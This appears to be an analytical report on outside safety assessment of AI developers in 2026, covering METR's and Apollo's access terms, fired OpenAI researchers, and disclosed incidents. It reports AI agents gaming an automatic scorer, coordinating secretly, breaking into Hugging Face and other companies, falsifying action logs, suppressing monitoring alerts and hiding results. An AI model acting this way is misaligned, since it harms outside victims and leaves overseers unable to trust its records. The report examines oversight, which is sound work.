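Several critics said that Altman had promised more. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She added that these conversations help assessors find their blind spots. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the work they would do, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI had presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge.

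OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Both sides can be right, because assessors can have deep access to one part of a company and none to another. METR may not need Slack to look for misbehaviour in a training run if OpenAI gives it the saved models and transcripts. But this access is not much like an employee's, since an ordinary employee can talk to any colleague and read discussions outside her own project. The restrictions matter most for problems that nobody thought to include in an assessor's task. Charnock and colleagues admit that a messaging system is hard to open partially, since it mixes safety matters with personal information and commercial strategy.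 A developer could compromise by letting assessors search the channels used by safety and training teams.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, six weeks before the pilot was announced, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures. The violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

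Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

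On 8 October the three dismissed researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. According to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), they wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that they also denied being the source of a news article about security concerns around OpenAI's latest model.

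OpenAI answered the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It did not describe the violations, citing the privacy of employment matters, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

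The dismissals could reduce detection even if they were justified. Other employees know that OpenAI dismissed a person whose job was to talk to METR, and that his dealings with an outside evaluator were part of the reason, but they do not know what he did wrong. A cautious employee may therefore tell assessors as little as possible.

Assessors could learn of fewer violations if employees are afraid to talk to them, even with the same formal access. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has 100 violations, and assessors can find 30 of them from logs and documents. Employees know about another 40 that left no clear record. If they mention half of those, the assessors learn of 50 violations. If fear reduces the share to one in ten, the assessors learn of only 34. A rule like Apollo's would also require assessors to confirm what employees told them before publishing it. If they could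 confirm half of the 20 violations employees mentioned in the first case, their report would include 40.

OpenAI's list of approved employees might help the people on it, since they at least know they may talk. It is less helpful to an engineer who has seen a violation but is not on the list. She can contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with her. She has no equivalent of the private office where a nuclear plant's employees can talk to a resident inspector. METR proposed a similar arrangement the day before Anthropic's announcement, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff. A written rule on what employees may tell assessors would also help, because it would protect trade secrets without leaving employees to guess what is allowed.

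### Who funds the assessors

METR does not take payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens (credits for using a company's models), according to METR's *Featured Research*. These credits can be valuable, as the $400,000 cost of analysing the Hugging Face incident suggests. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably afford to lose one company's credits. Lost access would be harder to replace, because donors cannot supply an AI company's unreleased models or internal logs.

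METR and Redwood Research have been unusually open about the pressure this creates. Their investigation at OpenAI grew from two planned days to six, and they received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits. After OpenAI commented on their report, they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but they said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. They also said that when drafting, editing and redacting, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents, a concern that does not depend on being paid. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

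Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He sees the refusal as a sign of its motives, but he also thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work for OpenAI. A company that might sell itself to the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. This matters more if the public treats Goodfire's findings as an independent verdict than if Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers fix faults. Faculty, which Anthropic has also chosen as an evaluator, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture and so could have a commercial interest in other work for AI developers.

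Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own assessors. Gujarat's regulator dealt with a similar conflict of interest by assigning pollution auditors at random, but that requires a large pool of auditors. Few organisations are qualified to assess AI developers, and METR already works with both companies, so a random draw would often select the same one. A central fund could still pay the assessors and buy their computing credits, but the companies would keep control of access, which may matter more to assessors than the money.

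A ban on working at two developers at once would make the shortage worse. METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI if the ban applied to organisations, or use a separate team for each if it applied only to individuals. Either version would help protect trade secrets, but assessors would have fewer chances to notice that a practice one company accepts as normal is unusual elsewhere.

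### The two arrangements compared

The table compares Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo, using the terms reported by late November 2026.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Access:** time and staff | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months |
| **Access:** systems | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records relevant to the task; no internal Slack |
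| **Access:** employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with colleagues | Approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
| **Authority** | No reported power to stop training or a release | No reported power to stop training or a release |
| **Reporting:** publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports; employees' statements need attestation or independent proof |
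| **Reporting:** redaction | Narrow categories; METR may publicly question a redaction | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect |
| **Choice of assessor** | Anthropic | OpenAI |

METR is in a stronger position in most rows, particularly on access to employees. Neither organisation is reported to have the power to stop anything, so both depend on publicity and on the company's willingness to act. Resident nuclear inspectors cannot shut down a reactor themselves, but they work for an agency that can.

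The arrangements also differ in whether they could expose employees who break the company's rules. Amodei argued for embedded evaluators partly because they could verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Since METR is allowed to report on Anthropic's practices and incidents, it could compare the company's records with its Responsible Scaling Policy. But no reported term requires METR to check compliance with each rule in the policy, and six people may well decide that studying the models is a better use of their time.

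OpenAI's four projects concern models, training and monitoring. Apollo could find a rule violation while reading the records of changes to training, but looking for violations is not its task. Apollo could correctly report that a model had not tried to subvert its developers even if an executive had let the training continue without the required safeguards.

Charnock and colleagues propose some checks on staff within their three subjects. For example, assessors could test whether employees follow the company's own criteria for deciding which agents to confine, and examine who approved an increase in an agent's permissions. The law may impose a broader duty. Illinois' SB 315 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law, though the developer would still choose the auditor.

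## Who detected the safety failures at AI developers in 2026

AI developers disclosed a series of safety failures in 2026, most of them before embedded assessors had started work at Anthropic or OpenAI. These cases give some idea of who finds a failure when nobody independent is on site, but they don't show how well embedded assessment works. A dash in the table means the accounts cited below don't give that detail.

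| Case | When it happened | When someone discovered it | Who found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; traced to OpenAI's agents on 20 July | Hugging Face, the victim; OpenAI says it also noticed | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic's models broke into three companies during misconfigured tests | From April | 21–30 July | Anthropic, reviewing old records | 30 July |
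| OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites (alleged) | June | — | — | By 16 November |
| An incident at Meta | — | — | — | By 8 August |
| 44 incidents at major developers, including Google | By May | — | METR documented them | May |
| A gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers | Over eleven months | — | Anthropic | 14 August |
| OpenAI's internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts | — | — | OpenAI | Early October |

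### How the cases came to light

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) dates OpenAI's announcement to 21 July. Freedman and Hadfield write in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity and that OpenAI says it did too. OpenAI may therefore have noticed a problem some days before it knew what the problem was.

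OpenAI also had an earlier warning. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents had been leaving notes for one another during training since May and had gained internet access by the end of that month. In early July OpenAI took the affected system offline and rebuilt it, but agents were communicating again by 8 July. As with the permit system on Piper Alpha, someone had found a fault, but the repair did not last.

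Anthropic found its three breaches only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. A contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet, and models meant to attack practice targets broke into real companies. Freedman and Hadfield report that a model stole data in one case and planted malicious software in another. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) says that the tests dated back to April and that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. The records had therefore contained evidence of at least one breach for about three months. Anthropic could see the violation as soon as it had a reason to look, which suggests that the problem was inattention more than a lack of access or knowledge.

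Much less is public about the other cases. Freedman and Hadfield mention Meta's only in passing. The Australian case comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). METR's Frontier Risk Report documents 44 incidents, including Google's, in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by inventing results or hiding what they had done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for that report. Company staff may well have noticed many of the 44 incidents first, so METR did not necessarily detect them all.

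### The failures that are missing

The table omits failures that nobody detected and failures that a company detected but did not disclose. Freedman and Hadfield argue that if OpenAI or Anthropic had stayed silent, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents, confirmed what happened or required disclosure. This is slightly overstated, because Hugging Face discovered an attack on itself, and Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that developers disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers had found them. But victims and outside researchers can find only failures that leave a trace outside the developer. If an agent disables a monitor on an internal server, only the developer is likely to know.

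Voluntary disclosure also distorts the public record of who finds failures. Suppose a developer's staff find 40 failures and disclose 10 of them, while victims find 5 and publicise them all. A reader of the public list would conclude that victims found a third of the failures, when they found only one in nine. This could partly explain the prominence of Hugging Face in the 2026 record, since a victim can announce an attack whether or not the developer wants it to.

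A change in company policy can also change the number of disclosures. On 16 September OpenAI published an incident disclosure framework that promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. If OpenAI keeps that promise, it will report more incidents even if its agents behave no worse. A developer with no such policy might look safer because it discloses less, just as the insider looked better than the outsider in the invented punch-press records.

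### Broken rules and overstepped limits

An AI agent oversteps a limit when it does something its developer has forbidden or tried to prevent, such as entering another company's computers. The same incident can also involve an employee breaking a rule, for example by starting a test without a check that the company requires. An inspector would look for the agent's conduct in its transcript, a record of its actions and reasoning, and for the employee's conduct in approvals, configuration records and the memories of colleagues.

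Anthropic's breaches began with a human mistake that an inspector could have found, without knowing anything about AI, by checking whether the testing environment had an internet connection. Fixing it would probably have kept the three companies safe, even though the models would attack them if connected. At OpenAI, by contrast, staff deliberately ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. The dispute in California is partly about whether that decision broke any law.

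*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifier, a filter that screens a model's conversations for dangerous content. According to the post, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse as a result. The gap did not depend on an agent overstepping its limits. This is the closest case in the table to a missing press guard, because a safeguard was absent and people could have checked for it, but apparently nobody did for most of a year.

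None of these disclosures describes an employee who knowingly broke a safety rule. Such violations may be rare, but they may also go undetected, because developers record what their agents do in far more detail than what their staff do, and outside assessors have mostly studied the agents. A company may also find it easier to publish a technical report about an agent's behaviour than to admit that a manager skipped a required test.

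Inspectors in other industries often learn of violations from the violator's colleagues, but AI agents have not helped in this way. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that investigators found only a handful of roughly 1,200 agents that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did. Some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and most of those continued anyway.

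### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

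The researchers answered seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, dates that OpenAI set. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process and its plans to prevent a repeat. The inquiry therefore could not establish which employees had noticed what and when, or whether anyone had ignored a rule. The researchers also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims. The National Transportation Safety Board had much more freedom when it investigated the Boeing door panel blowout, and could criticise the regulator's inspections as well as the factory's work.

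The evidence was also less reliable than instrument readings. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that, for the analysis they delegated to AI, the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They did not notice it lying in its analysis, but wrote that they were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". An accident investigator would have a similar difficulty if crew members had to summarise the evidence about their own colleagues for him.

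Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the model would sabotage this inquiry, but he expects that to change as models improve. Investigators could reduce the risk by using a different developer's model, or by having people re-read a random sample of what the model summarised. This back-check would at least let them estimate how much the model had missed.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The private version contained over 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. Readers can therefore follow most of the argument but cannot check the transcripts.

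Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR called on developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder. It wanted those researchers to trace the causes of an agent's behaviour back to its training, but the August inquiry did not cover incidents during training. The inquiry provides good evidence of what the agents did from 8 July onwards, but much less evidence of why OpenAI failed to stop them.

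### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

METR's work at Anthropic that autumn had no accident behind it. It examined whether the company had correctly judged how close it was to one of the thresholds in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. If AI systems do more and more of the research needed to build their successors, each new model may arrive sooner than the last, with less time to check that it is safe. Anthropic therefore set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

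- Anthropic observes or expects its models' abilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Rodriguez writes that Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor all of its own AI development by the time it reaches the threshold. A company that is late to recognise that it has crossed the threshold could therefore be late with its precautions without anyone knowingly breaking a rule.

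In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not doubled its pace. It was less certain in the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a factor just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

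On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because a company sets an early-warning threshold to give itself time to act before the danger is serious. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

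Anthropic's staff had already noticed and recorded the awkward number, and METR made it public. This somewhat resembles the two record books at Upper Big Branch, where outsiders could not read the fuller account. The important difference is that Anthropic gave METR its fuller account and let METR describe the discrepancy.

### Eleven weeks of evidence

The second paper, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and records of code. METR also held about 15 interviews with key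 staff. The interviews covered a wide range of topics but excluded particularly sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. From all the evidence, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

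These ranges lie on both sides of two, so the measurements don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The baseline also matters, because if AI was already helping noticeably in the months before October 2025, the acceleration over unaided research is larger than METR's figure. The wording of the second condition could lower the figure. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. At double speed, AI would then account for 0.8 of the extra year of progress made each year, so a strict reader who wanted AI alone to account for the doubling would get 1.8 instead of 2. It is therefore harder to decide whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold than it is for an inspector to decide whether a press without a guard breaks the rule.

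Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in this project or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That week, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to pin down, but did not say whether the company had crossed the threshold. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood against its policy.

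### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore know roughly what METR concluded, but they cannot check its more detailed estimates of the acceleration, its analysis of bottlenecks (such as a shortage of data) that might slow progress, or most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but its understanding of them changed several times as it received more information. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations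 were very unsure how to combine it, so another analyst with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That argument is serious, and it would also apply to a reviewer with no commercial interest. But Anthropic benefits from secrecy either way, and readers cannot tell which passages it removed for safety and which for business. A second reviewer could read the full report and say publicly whether the evidence supports it, without revealing the evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the report, which would allow a similar check.

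METR also carried out two lighter reviews. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the same section of Anthropic's February risk report, and said it expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report accordingly. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report using only its internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers had seen little beyond the report itself, so there was less to remove. The November papers, by contrast, suggest that a developer may give an assessor more access and then publish a smaller share of what the assessor learns.

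Neither November paper came out of the agreement that put METR's staff inside Anthropic. McCandlish wrote that the work was separate from the embedded evaluators and began well before them. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November papers, but the later agreement limits redactions to narrow categories. The effect of that limit on what readers see will depend on whether those categories cover the kind of material in the November papers.

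### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office claims that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI has acknowledged some of the facts in the suit, but other accusations are disputed or untested.

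| Claim | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI acknowledges it, and the outside inquiry supports it |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The complaint says that OpenAI reported this to the state |
| OpenAI's models accessed non-public Australian government data in June | Alleged in the complaint |
| OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Alleged |
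| OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance | Alleged; no court has ruled |

International Business Times UK stresses that OpenAI reported the 80 cases and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out his company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

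The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. But the court could count violations differently, and giving up the profits might cost far more.

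A lawsuit can also uncover violations that an invited assessor cannot. METR saw what OpenAI agreed to share about the dates OpenAI had set. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, and if the case goes ahead, the state can seek internal messages and question employees under oath about decisions outside METR's scope. That would be the best chance so far to learn whether staff broke rules before the attack. But the suit also relies on incidents OpenAI reported itself. A developer's lawyers could conclude that reporting fewer incidents or keeping fewer records is safer, and the state and the public would then learn less.

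Freedman and Hadfield would rather not rely on companies to volunteer information. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. As they describe it, the review would assess whether the rules are good enough, so these organisations might never examine the records that show whether staff followed them.
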